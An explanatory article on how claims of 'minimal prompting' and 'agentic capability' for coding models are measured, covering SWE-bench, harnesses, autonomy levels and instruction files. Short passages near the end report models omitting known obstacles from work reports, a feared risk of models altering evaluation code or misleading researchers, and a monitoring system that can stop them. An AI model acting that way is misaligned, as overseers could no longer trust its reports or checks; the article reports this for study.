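# Agentic Capability and "Minimal Prompting" in Coding Models: What the Claims Mean and How They Are Measured

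## The claim made for GPT-5, and how a coding agent works

GPT-5 is a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own. The US company OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025. These models also write computer code, and software companies sell them inside coding agents, which let a model read files, run commands and edit code in repeated steps until it stops. A person writes a request, or prompt, describing the result they want in ordinary language, and the agent attempts the work. How much labour this saves depends a good deal on how much the person must write beforehand and how closely they must supervise afterwards, so companies that sell these tools make claims about both.

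GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where developers store code and work on it together, made one such claim in its product changelog on 6 August 2025, when it announced that GPT-5 was available in GitHub Models, a service for trying out models from several companies. GitHub wrote that the model "handles complex coding tasks with minimal prompting" and has "enhanced agentic capabilities", meaning roughly that it is better at pursuing a goal through many steps with tools. The entry went up before OpenAI launched the model, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that GitHub had deleted it. It has since reappeared. On 7 August GitHub began to offer a preview of GPT-5 in Copilot, its coding assistant, to customers on paid plans, and made a broader claim, that GPT-5 excelled at "end-to-end complex coding tasks" and at "large implementations with minimal prompting". GitHub (2025) made the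 model generally available in Copilot on 9 September.

GitHub gave no score, test or worked example to support either August entry. It did not build the model, but it distributes it and sells the subscriptions through which many developers access it. Microsoft was more careful on launch day, writing that "OpenAI says" the model can complete longer and more complex coding tasks.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), the model scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real software projects, against 69.1% for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. It also used 22% fewer output tokens (the word fragments in which models write) and 45% fewer tool calls than o3. According to the chart's notes, OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 tasks because their solutions did not reliably pass on its own machines. GPT-5 therefore solved about 357 of 477 tasks, and counting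 the omitted tasks as failures would put its score near 71%. OpenAI also gave GPT-5 a short extra prompt that stressed thorough checking, and reported that the same prompt had not helped o3.

OpenAI's announcement says that GPT-5 "can follow very detailed instructions with high accuracy", but it does not contain the phrase "minimal prompting". A model that follows a two-page specification exactly might still guess badly when given only one line. Other passages are closer to GitHub's wording. OpenAI called GPT-5 more proactive than its past models at finishing ambitious tasks "without pausing for your go-ahead", and it showed what the model could do with a single prompt, using examples that it described as cherry-picked. One of those prompts, for a coffee subscription's web page, is about 70 words long and includes the price, the target customer and the length of sign-up to aim for.

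The advice to developers is divided in the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* warns that vague or contradictory instructions can be more damaging to GPT-5 than to other models, because GPT-5 spends effort trying to reconcile them. The guide also reports that the team at Cursor, which makes a code editor, got the most reliable results from structured, scoped prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, written for a later model, recommends shorter prompts that describe the outcome and let the model decide how to reach it. "Minimal" could refer to the length of the request, the information in it or the number of follow-ups.

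### One bug, step by step

A model by itself only produces text. The harness, the software around the model, turns some of that text into actions. Bolin (2026), who works on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes its cycle in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a request to run a command. If it is a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model returns a message with no tool call.

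For example, someone reported a bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Its function `kernS`, which turns text into a mathematical expression, crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` with an error about a variable named `kern`, because the function tried to read that variable before it had a value. The report, which appears in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), consists of a title and a few lines of code that trigger the crash.

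Anthropic, a rival developer, has published extracts from a run in which its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model, now several generations old, fixed a different bug. The same steps would apply to `kernS` as follows. The agent lists the repository's folders to learn where things are. It writes a short script that calls `kernS` on the reported input and runs it. If the script crashes with the reported error, the agent has reproduced the bug. It then opens the source file, edits the lines that leave `kern` without a value, and runs the script again. If the script still crashes, with the same error or a new one, the error text is added to the prompt and the model tries another edit. When the script returns the right expression, the model sends a closing message and the run ends.

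The model decides when to end the run, and it can be wrong. Anthropic found that its agent often judged a task solved when its work later failed the graders' tests, which it could not see. The published example took 12 steps. Some other runs took more than 100, and in some the model continued until it had filled its context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. Bolin notes that the closing message may be a question to the user instead of a report of success, in which case the agent waits for an answer.

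The user's request is only the last part of what the model receives at the start. Before it, Codex adds instructions written for that model, a list of the available tools, the folders the agent may write to, rules on when to ask permission, any standing instructions the user has stored, and the current working directory. Bolin's example request, "Add an architecture diagram to the README.md", is seven words at the end of a much longer text.

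All of this affects scores. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of tasks on an easier subset of SWE-bench with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one. For this reason, the benchmark's maintainers describe the Verified leaderboard as a comparison of whole systems and run a separate comparison of the models themselves. A figure such as 74.9% therefore measures GPT-5 together with a harness and a set of standing instructions.

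### How a repair becomes a benchmark task

On GitHub, an issue is a public ticket that reports a bug or asks for a feature. A pull request is a proposed code change, which the project's maintainers may merge, or accept into the project. Projects also keep automatic tests, small programs that check whether the code still behaves as it should. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses all three to test coding ability. The issue poses a problem, the merged pull request solves it, and the tests that came with the solution can grade other attempts.

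SWE-bench started from 93,139 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. Of these, 11,407 had been merged by maintainers, resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. Each project's tests were then run before and after the fix. A candidate was kept only if the software installed and ran properly and at least one test went from failing to passing. Tasks whose tests called functions introduced by the fix were also dropped, since no one could guess the names. This left 2,294 tasks.

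For each task, the researchers split the original pull request in two. The change to the program became the reference solution, and the change to the test files supplied the hidden tests. The agent sees neither of these. It gets the codebase from just before the fix, and its request is the text of the issue plus any comments posted there before work on the fix began. Issues average 195 words, and the longest has 4,477. The codebases average 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files, and the reference solution changes an average of 32.8 lines in 1.7 files, so finding the right place to edit is a large part of the work.

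Each change is graded automatically with two kinds of tests. Fail-to-pass tests failed before the original fix and passed after it. For `kernS`, the test calls the function on the input from the report and checks that the result equals `2*x/(x-1)`. Pass-to-pass tests passed before the fix and must still pass afterward, to check that the agent hasn't broken anything else. A typical task has about 50 of these. The agent resolves a task only if every test passes, and the resolution rate is the percentage of tasks resolved. The best model in the 2023 paper, Claude 2, reached 1.96%, but it had no agent loop. A search program selected some files, and the model wrote its whole change in a single response.

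SWE-bench Verified, on which GPT-5 scored 74.9%, is a cleaned-up selection from these tasks. OpenAI, together with the benchmark's creators, hired 93 software developers to examine 1,699 of them, with three developers on each. The reviewers judged whether the issue contained enough information for a fair attempt and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. One serious objection from one of the three was enough to remove a task. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for underspecified issues and 61.1% for unfair tests, and the screening removed 68.3% in all. OpenAI conceded that this was probably overzealous, but it wanted to be confident that the remaining tasks were feasible. (Flaws in the tests survived even so.)

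The reviewers also estimated how long each repair would take an experienced engineer who was able to work out the solution. They estimated under 15 minutes for 196 of the final 500 tasks and more than an hour for only 45. OpenAI had included as many of these longer tasks as it could and filled the remaining places at random.

### From the score to the claim

GitHub never used the score to argue for its claim, so anyone who wants to do that has to supply the argument. It would be roughly that an agent built on GPT-5 resolved 74.9% of the tasks OpenAI ran, and therefore a user can give GPT-5 a complex coding task in a few words and leave it to work alone. That inference requires five premises.

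1. The benchmark's request resembles what a user would write. On SWE-bench the request is an issue, and Epoch AI, a research institute, describes the agent's starting material as what a repository maintainer would see. The premise is that a Copilot user's few lines would tell the agent about as much as an issue that three reviewers had accepted as clear.

2. Where a request leaves something open, the agent fills it in as the user would wish, or asks. Both courses are possible in a product such as Codex, while SWE-bench has nobody to answer a question. Developers can also steer the choice. Among the sample instructions in the OpenAI guide for GPT-5 is one that tells the model not to ask the human to confirm assumptions, but to settle on the most reasonable one, proceed and document it. Under that instruction everything rests on the quality of the guess.

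3. The tasks are as long and as hard as the work claimed, and success on them is repeatable. The work claimed is "large implementations", and the work measured is mostly repairs that reviewers put at under an hour. Repeatability means that an agent which fixes `kernS` today would fix it again tomorrow, and would also cope with a similar bug that someone had described in slightly different words.

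4. Passing the tests means that the work is acceptable. For `kernS` this amounts to saying that if the function returns the right expression and the older tests still pass, a SymPy maintainer would be content to merge the change as it stands.

5. The measured run had no more human help than the user will give. Help here covers what people prepare in advance as well as what they do while the agent works. The OpenAI guide prints a set of standing instructions for SWE-bench Verified, which inform the model that the user "is very patient", that some tests are hidden and that it must check its solution two and three times over. OpenAI does not state that these are the instructions behind the 74.9%, although they fit its description of a short prompt about verification. A user who types one line into Copilot writes nothing of the sort, so the premise holds for that user only if the product supplies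 equivalent guidance or the model does as well without it.

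## What developers and laboratories mean by "agentic capability"

GitHub also described GPT-5 as having "enhanced agentic capabilities", a phrase with no agreed definition. A workable definition is how well a system can pursue a goal through many steps with tools when it is allowed to. A repair like the one to `kernS` requires choosing the next step, recovering from a failed edit, keeping the original bug in mind and judging when to stop. An agent may do some of these well and others badly, as Anthropic's did when it stopped too soon.

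Announcements and press coverage often conflate this ability with the freedom people give a system, the product built around the model, and general intelligence.

### Capability and autonomy

Autonomy is how much people actually let a system do on its own. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user. They argue that developers can set this level separately from the agent's capability.

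A strong model that must ask permission before every command might be able to fix `kernS` in a dozen steps, but someone has to approve each one. Feng and colleagues give a similar example of an agent that scores well on benchmarks but has low autonomy because it must consult its user before each action. The approval rule may cancel most of the labour the agent would have saved, but it doesn't change the model's ability or its score on a benchmark where nobody has to approve anything.

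Conversely, a weak model left running overnight has high autonomy but may produce nothing useful. How long an agent runs unattended is therefore poor evidence of what it can do, and better models sometimes run for less time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the model it launched on 3 September 2026, reports results on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer through its screen. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

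The hardest case to classify is a fixed script that calls a model at each step. For example, a program might send each new bug report to a model every night, ask for a patch, run the tests and open a pull request if they pass. Nobody is involved, so autonomy is high. Feng and colleagues would also count the program as an agent, because their definition covers any software system that contains an AI model and acts within an environment. But the programmer chose the order of the steps, and the model never has to decide what to do next or whether it has finished. A good result from the script shows that the model writes good patches, but it is little evidence of agentic capability. The 2023 SWE-bench runs worked this way, with a search program picking the files and the model answering once. The boundary is blurry, though, because a script that also feeds failed test output back to the model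 and lets it request other files is close to the loop that Codex uses.

Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. In practice, an agent's agency depends largely on its tools. In their example, an agent that can only call a calculator but processes sums in the background all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy. An agent that has many tools but stops to ask for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

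Their definition of autonomy describes how an agent is designed to operate, which can differ from how people use it. A person who approves every command without reading it gives the agent far more freedom than its designers planned.

### One model, several products

Developers buy a model inside a harness, with permissions and defaults that the seller has chosen. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra into Codex, and on launch day Cognition built the same model into the harness of its coding agent, Devin. On 29 September OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, about "dots", always-on agents that also run on GPT-6 Astra. Users of these products may have quite different experiences of how much the same model can do alone.

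The harness affects GPT-6 Astra's scores too, as it did GPT-4's on SWE-bench. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which an agent enters an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard test of ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, and 99.9% with a setup that let the model keep its own reasoning between moves. The standard test deletes that reasoning after every move so that models from different companies compete on equal terms. OpenAI's announcement gives only the higher figure. In a footnote, OpenAI says that its harness changes two settings to better match real-world performance and that the changes do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

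Both figures are legitimate. The lower one is better for comparing models across companies, and the higher one is probably closer to what a customer gets from a product that keeps the reasoning. People who claim that a model "can work unaided" usually don't say which harness they mean.

Persistence over a long task, one of the things people most often mean by "agentic", depends on the harness too. When a session outgrows the context window, coding agents have usually compressed the earlier work into a summary, which may omit why a fix failed. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a way for Codex to keep notes across context windows and search earlier windows for requirements or test results. At launch the feature was experimental and users had to switch it on, so two people running the same model in the same product could have had agents with different memory capabilities.

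### General intelligence

When GPT-6 Astra came out, the discussion soon moved to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that people might look back on the model as the beginning of AGI. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* also noted that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days earlier.

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Business Standard divides this definition into breadth, the ability to do many kinds of work, and autonomy, the ability to work without someone directing every action. Agentic capability differs from both. A system that could repair any Python bug on its own but do nothing else would have a great deal of agentic capability and no breadth.

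General and agentic tests can also rank models differently. On the Intelligence Index, which the model-comparison firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 60.9, according to OpenAI. On AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can carry out a multistep workflow, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 18.1%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored well above both on the index, at 65.7, but got 31.4% on AutomationBench. Choosing among these three by general score would therefore have led to the wrong model for unattended work, at least for workflows like these.

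A near-perfect agentic score also does not establish generality. ARC Prize declined to treat the 99.9% score as proof of AGI because the benchmark's environments are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world.

### Five levels of autonomy

Scales of automation are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea vehicles. The car industry's levels of driving automation are a later example. For AI agents, the framework adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues and calls for stricter controls at higher levels.

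Feng and colleagues name each level after the role left to the user. To show that the levels are a matter of design, they keep one agent's model, tools, working environment and request the same at all five. The request is for a study of generative AI's effect on the US economy. The last column of the table below applies the same idea to the `kernS` bug.

| Level | User's role | Division of work | The `kernS` bug |
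|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | The developer finds the faulty lines and the agent suggests code |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do tasks; the user can edit the agent's work or take over | The agent reproduces the crash while the developer writes the fix |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | The agent plans and writes the repair, and asks which output format the project prefers |
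| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only for a go-ahead in specified risky situations | The agent does everything, but asks before it installs a package |
| 5 | Observer | The agent has full autonomy; the user can only monitor | The agent repairs and merges while the developer watches a log |

The change from level 2 to level 3 is larger than the names suggest. A collaborator (level 2) can take over the work at any moment and finish it by hand, while a consultant (level 3) may lack that control and have to pause the agent or send it a message asking for changes.

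Feng and colleagues put Devin at level 4. Codex with GPT-6 Astra seems to belong between levels 3 and 4, judging by OpenAI's description. The agent can send a question and carry on with work that does not depend on the answer. If no reply comes, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate, but it waits before consequential decisions. Asking about preferences is level 3 behaviour, and waiting only when the stakes are high is level 4. Settings also change the product's level, since Bolin's account of Codex includes rules on when the agent must ask permission. Feng and colleagues think the word "copilot" suits level 1, but GitHub's claim that GPT-5 in Copilot could manage "large implementations with minimal prompting" describes a level well above that.

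A strong model that must ask before every command is hard to place in this scheme. Feng and colleagues regard such an agent as having low autonomy, and its need for approval matches level 1, where an agent carries out its own suggestions only after the user approves them. But at level 1 the user also does the planning, whereas this agent does its own, as at level 3 or 4. The levels combine who plans with who gives permission, and these can vary separately in coding products.

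A quoted autonomy level needs its scale named, because scales number the levels differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and tests, reproduces a scale by Morris and colleagues on which level 2 is "AI as a consultant" and level 3 is "AI as a collaborator". On Feng and colleagues' scale, level 2 is collaboration and level 3 makes the human the consultant. The compendium also repeats a 2025 judgement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That is plausible if full autonomy means performing all tasks without oversight, as it does on one of the scales in the compendium. If it means only that the user can do nothing but watch, a simple background program could qualify.

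### What the 2026 launches claimed

OpenAI's announcements use "agentic" and similar terms for a fairly consistent set of abilities: operating a computer through its screen, finishing work that takes many steps, keeping to the original goal when the user sends corrections, and asking the user when needed. OpenAI claimed all of these abilities for GPT-6 Astra and told users they could delegate with greater confidence in its judgement. It also called GPT-6 Astra the best model for software engineering to date.

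The table gives OpenAI's published scores on the tests most relevant to those claims, along with scores for Anthropic and Google models where OpenAI listed them. Scores are percentages except in the last row, which gives an index.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (computer use, with partial credit) | 72.6 | 65.7 | – | 70.2 | – |
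| Agents' Last Exam (multistep professional work) | 59.3 | 53.6 | – | 55.5 | – |
| AutomationBench (workflows) | 41.4 | 18.1 | 31.4 | 26.9 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 57.9 | 37.3 | 55.8 | 52.6 | 19.1 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 74.1 | 72.7 | 67.4 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main (coding) | 53.3 | 47.5 | 50.9 | 53.4 | 43.6 |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index v1.4 | 67.0 | 65.1 | – | 68.1 | 61.2 |

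GPT-6 Astra's lead is large in automating workflows and small in coding. Claude Opus 5 was a tenth of a point ahead on FrontierCode and also scored higher on the Artificial Analysis index, so "best model for software engineering" depends on which benchmark is used. Google's small Gemini model came within 0.3 points of GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE but was almost 39 points behind it on Terminal-Bench. Both tests are supposed to measure agents doing technical work, but a launch announcement that quoted only one would give a very different impression from one that quoted only the other.

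Outside groups made most of these benchmarks, but OpenAI tested its own models on them, in its research environment or through its public interface, and reported the best score at any effort setting. On FrontierCode it also gave GPT-6 Astra an extra message about writing clean, mergeable code, similar to part of what the model receives in Codex. Some evidence was more independent. The OSWorld team reproduced the Claude result itself, and ARC Prize evaluated GPT-6 Astra on its own benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on alignment tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research. The praise from Cognition and the trading firm Jane Street was about internal benchmarks, and the quotations gave no numbers.

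OpenAI's claim closest to "minimal prompting" had the least evidence. The company wrote that GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps in a request from context and asks a focused question when the answer could change the outcome. It gave examples of this but published no score that measures it. It also published no score for its claim that the model keeps to the original request when a user steers it midway.

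On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for the hardest projects and GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model, for everyday work. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Sol as powering through "multistep agentic workflows". On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost, and 5.5 points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost. If the test and scoring had not changed since September, adding the gain to that month's figure would put GPT-6.2 Astra at about 64.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 at about 59%. OpenAI also reported a gain of 6.2 points on GDPval v2, its internal benchmark of long workflows from real projects in fields such as consulting and finance. On Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0, Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra at about a fifth of the cost. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad*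 (2026) cautioned that the comparisons with other leading models came from the company's own tests.

One finding in the accompanying safety report counts against unattended use. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a newsletter review by thezvi that quotes the report at length, includes OpenAI's statement that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Someone who delegates a task and reads only the closing message relies on the model to mention those obstacles. The two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend.

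Even good results on such tests support only a limited conclusion. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* calls the company's evaluations proxies, because nobody can put a model in every situation it might meet. OpenAI says it is still extending coverage of different harnesses, realistic research work and longer interactions. Those are the conditions under which people would leave an agent alone for hours.

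### How safety frameworks turn capability into thresholds

Laboratories also set thresholds for when an ability becomes dangerous. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines levels such as High and Critical for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement. The company commits to stronger safeguards when a model crosses a level.

The Critical level for cybersecurity, as OpenAI defined it before the September launch, specifies both the difficulty of the work and the absence of help. A model meets it if it can find and build working exploits for previously unknown flaws, of all severity levels, in many well-defended critical systems "without human intervention". A model also meets it if it can devise and carry out new strategies for a complete attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". This second condition resembles GitHub's claim about coding, in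 which a model completes a complex task from a few words of instruction without anyone steering it.

A threshold of this kind concerns what the model could do if allowed. OpenAI therefore tested GPT-6 Astra with its production safeguards off and judged that it had reached Critical. The version it sold refused requests for advanced work such as writing proof-of-concept exploits. Turning test results into a rating also takes judgement. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical, although Infobae reports that neither managed to attack a fully protected target and that the 15 hardest challenges went unsolved.

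Infobae also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI had released to the public that met the High threshold for AI self-improvement, which the site explains as the ability to contribute to improving AI systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) confirms this in passages quoted by thezvi, which describe GPT-6.2 Astra as the "first externally released model" to meet the threshold. GPT-6.2 Sol does not meet it, and OpenAI found in July that none of its GPT-5.6 models did either. The card's claim covers only released models, so a model that OpenAI kept in-house may have met the threshold earlier.

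The April 2025 edition of the Preparedness Framework set the High threshold at the point where a model helps every OpenAI researcher about as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. If that wording still applied in November 2026, a model could reach High by speeding up researchers who are still in charge, without doing research unaided, so a High rating here is weaker evidence of unattended ability than the Critical rating in cybersecurity.

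OpenAI assessed the level with five tests, in two stages:

- In Internal Research Debugging, the model gets code and logs from failed OpenAI experiments and must identify the cause.
- In KernelGen 1P, it writes a small program for an OpenAI chip that has to run faster than a reference version and give the same output.
- In NanoGPT, it tries to cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy.
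- In PostTrainBench Lite, it improves an already trained model on a given task within a fixed budget of time and computing power.
- In MLE-Bench Revised, it trains a model on data from a machine learning competition, and OpenAI scores the predictions on examples held back from it.

The first two form the initial stage. In December 2025, OpenAI had used a different set of tests for GPT-5.2: its own pull requests, the original MLE-Bench, PaperBench and OPQA. Only MLE-Bench carried over, in revised form, so the category is hard to track across a year of models.

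In all five tests, OpenAI set the goal in advance and can check the result. None of them tests whether a model can choose which experiment is worth running. thezvi thinks there are too few tests to give a good picture on their own, but that they are adequate when combined with experience of using the model inside the company. He also notes that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol scored very close together on OpenAI's version of a general capabilities index, even though only one of them reached High.

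The rating affected how much freedom OpenAI gave the model. According to Infobae, before expanding its internal use in Codex, the company evaluated the model's behaviour, isolated its research environments more strictly and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. One danger OpenAI described was that a model might alter evaluation code or mislead researchers about an experiment, in work that looked ordinary enough to pass automatic checks and human review.

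## What "minimal prompting" can mean

GitHub's other phrase, "minimal prompting", has no agreed definition either. Suppose a developer types "Server crashes on empty input, fix it" and the agent repairs the server. Someone who calls this minimal prompting could mean any of four things:

- Few words: the request is short.
- Little information: the request leaves out facts that an expert would need to be sure of producing the wanted result.
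- No prescribed steps: the request states the outcome, and the agent works out how to get there.
- No interventions: once the task has started, the person does not answer questions, approve commands, correct the work or redo it.

People probably conflate these meanings because a casual one-line request is often short and vague and doesn't specify a method. But the meanings differ in what they require of the agent. Brevity alone doesn't make the work harder, since a short request can be clear. If the request leaves out facts, the agent has to search for them or guess. If it leaves out steps, the agent has to plan, and if the user is away, the agent has to catch its own mistakes.

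### One crash, several requests

Suppose a web server accepts lists of records at `/import` and crashes on an empty request because it tries to read a first record that does not exist. The server could instead reject the request with status code 400, which marks the request as faulty, or accept it and report that nothing was imported. The prompt "Server crashes on empty input, fix it" describes the fault and its trigger, but not which repair the developer wants. The agent has to ask or guess, and the developer may have to intervene either way.

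Each of the following versions is minimal in only one of the four senses.

- Little information: "The server crashes on empty input and customers are complaining. First read the code, then write a test that reproduces the crash, then fix it, then run all the tests and review your own work. Please be thorough, because this one really matters to us." The five steps would suit nearly any bug. The agent learns nothing more about this one, so it asks which repair to make and the developer answers.
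- No prescribed steps: "An empty request to /import crashes the server. It should get a 400 response with the message 'no records supplied'. A valid request containing an empty list should still succeed, because the mobile app sends one every night. Don't change the format of any other response." The developer has chosen the repair and mentioned an exception that the agent could hardly have guessed. The developer then watches the run and approves two commands.
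- No interventions: the same text, followed by "Open import.py, add the check before the line that reads the first record, add a test for each case and run the test suite." The developer sends it and goes to lunch.
- Few words: "Do ticket 418." The ticket contains the whole of the previous request, steps included, and the developer stays to approve two commands.

| Request | Words typed | Facts about the bug or the fix | Steps | Team's standing instructions | Interventions |
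|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Server crashes on empty input, fix it" | 7 | 2 | 0 | None | 1 |
| Generic procedure | 45 | 2 | 5 | None | 1 |
| Description of the result | 46 | 7 | 0 | None | 2 |
| Result and steps, left alone | 70 | 9 | 4 | None | 0 |
| "Do ticket 418" | 3, plus 70 in the ticket | 9 | 4 | None | 2 |
| "Server crashes on empty input, fix it", with an instruction file | 7 | 2 | 0 | One rule that settles the choice | 0 |

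Moving 70 words into a ticket cuts the typing to three words but gives the agent the same information. In the last row, the project has an AGENTS.md file with the line "Answer any request the server cannot read with a 400 and a short message." The agent reads that rule and picks the right repair without asking. The request is minimal in all four senses, although a person still decided how the server should respond, perhaps months earlier.

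SWE-bench Verified tests agents under two of the four conditions. Nobody intervenes, and the issue generally leaves the method to the agent. But its issues are usually longer and clearer than the seven-word request about the crash, so a high score is evidence that an agent can plan and work alone, and much weaker evidence that it can handle such a short, vague request.

### Standing instructions

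People often supply the missing detail in standing instructions, which the agent receives before every request. *Using GPT-6.2*, OpenAI's prompting guide for the models it released in November 2026, advises developers to specify the outcome and the decisions that need the user's input when the agent works unsupervised. This is the "no prescribed steps" kind of minimal prompting. But the guide also provides passages for developers to paste into their standing instructions, including about 350 words on persistence and assumptions and about 175 on code style.

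Under the persistence passages, the model should take the next authorised step instead of proposing it. It should stop to ask only if the scope changes significantly, something blocks it, a decision belongs to the user, or the next action would be destructive or irreversible. Under the code-style passage, it should reuse existing code, preserve behaviour that other parts of the program rely on, and add tests only if the user or the project requires them or they would catch a specific fault that existing tests miss.

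OpenAI explains that a developer might need the persistence text because GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. A developer who wants the seven-word request to run to the end unattended may therefore paste in several hundred words first. The same text can be reused for every later task, so the added effort per request can be tiny. The guide gives no figures for how much any of the passages helps.

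Harness makers also write text that goes to the model with every step. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured the system prompt and tool descriptions in three coding agents. These totaled 16,600 tokens in Anthropic's Claude Code, 7,000 in the open-source OpenCode, and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately bare harness.

Standing instructions help only as far as the model follows them. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) compares two systems in which one agent writes code and another reviews it. One of them, CodeScribe, enforced its iteration limit in code. The other, built on Claude Code, stated its rules only in the prompt, and its writing phases often exceeded the limit of 30, once reaching 67. The comparison included only three runs of the Claude Code version, which also carried over notes from earlier sessions.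 Even so, someone who plans to leave an agent unattended may need a programmer to enforce limits in code.

### Instruction files

A project's developers can write standing instructions for coding agents in a file, named CLAUDE.md for Claude Code and AGENTS.md for Codex. These files usually cover how to build and test the project and which conventions its code follows. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of 22,854 popular and active repositories, found one or both files in the top folder of 6,006 (26.3%).

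If these files could make up for a short request, agents should solve more tasks with them. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* with four pairings of agent and model: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with a small open model. They used 300 SWE-bench tasks from projects without instruction files, and built 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose instruction files averaged 641 words. Each agent worked once without a file and once with a file that an agent had generated using the command recommended by the agent's developer. On the new tasks, each agent also worked with the file written by the project's developers.

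The generated files lowered the average resolution rate by 0.5% on the SWE-bench tasks and by 2% on the new ones, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant. The generated files raised costs by 20% and 23% on the two sets of tasks, and the developers' files raised them by up to 19%.

The lack of a gain was not caused by agents ignoring the files. Agents used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. Agents with a file also ran more tests and read more of the project, which probably explains much of the extra cost. Many of the files contained an overview of the project, but agents with a file reached the relevant code no sooner than agents without one.

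Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, reached a more favourable result on speed. They had Codex redo 124 small pull requests from ten projects, with and without an AGENTS.md file. With the file, the median time per task fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and median output tokens fell by 17%. They did not grade the code for correctness, although they inspected 50 results to rule out empty or trivial ones. The median total token count hardly changed, so their result conflicts less with the cost findings than it first appears to.

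*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared three conditions on real pull requests from three projects: no context file, the whole file in every prompt, and a set of reference pages the agent could consult when it chose. Each agent attempted each task three times per condition, for 288 graded runs in all.

| Agent | No file | Whole file | Reference pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15 tasks | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
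| Codex with GPT-5.5, 17 tasks | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

The experiment has so few tasks that Khatri calculates it would detect a 30-point difference only 57% of the time. His analysis of the near misses is more informative than the percentages. In one, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a failure. The instruction file contained no fact that would have prevented this, because the mistake was a poor design choice.

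Khatri did find one case where a file seemed to help. The file for `opshin`, a compiler, warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and its average time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. The comparison covered only five tasks and the results were not statistically significant, but it is plausible that the warning saved time by reducing full test runs. Putting the warning in the file also saves the user from repeating it in every request.

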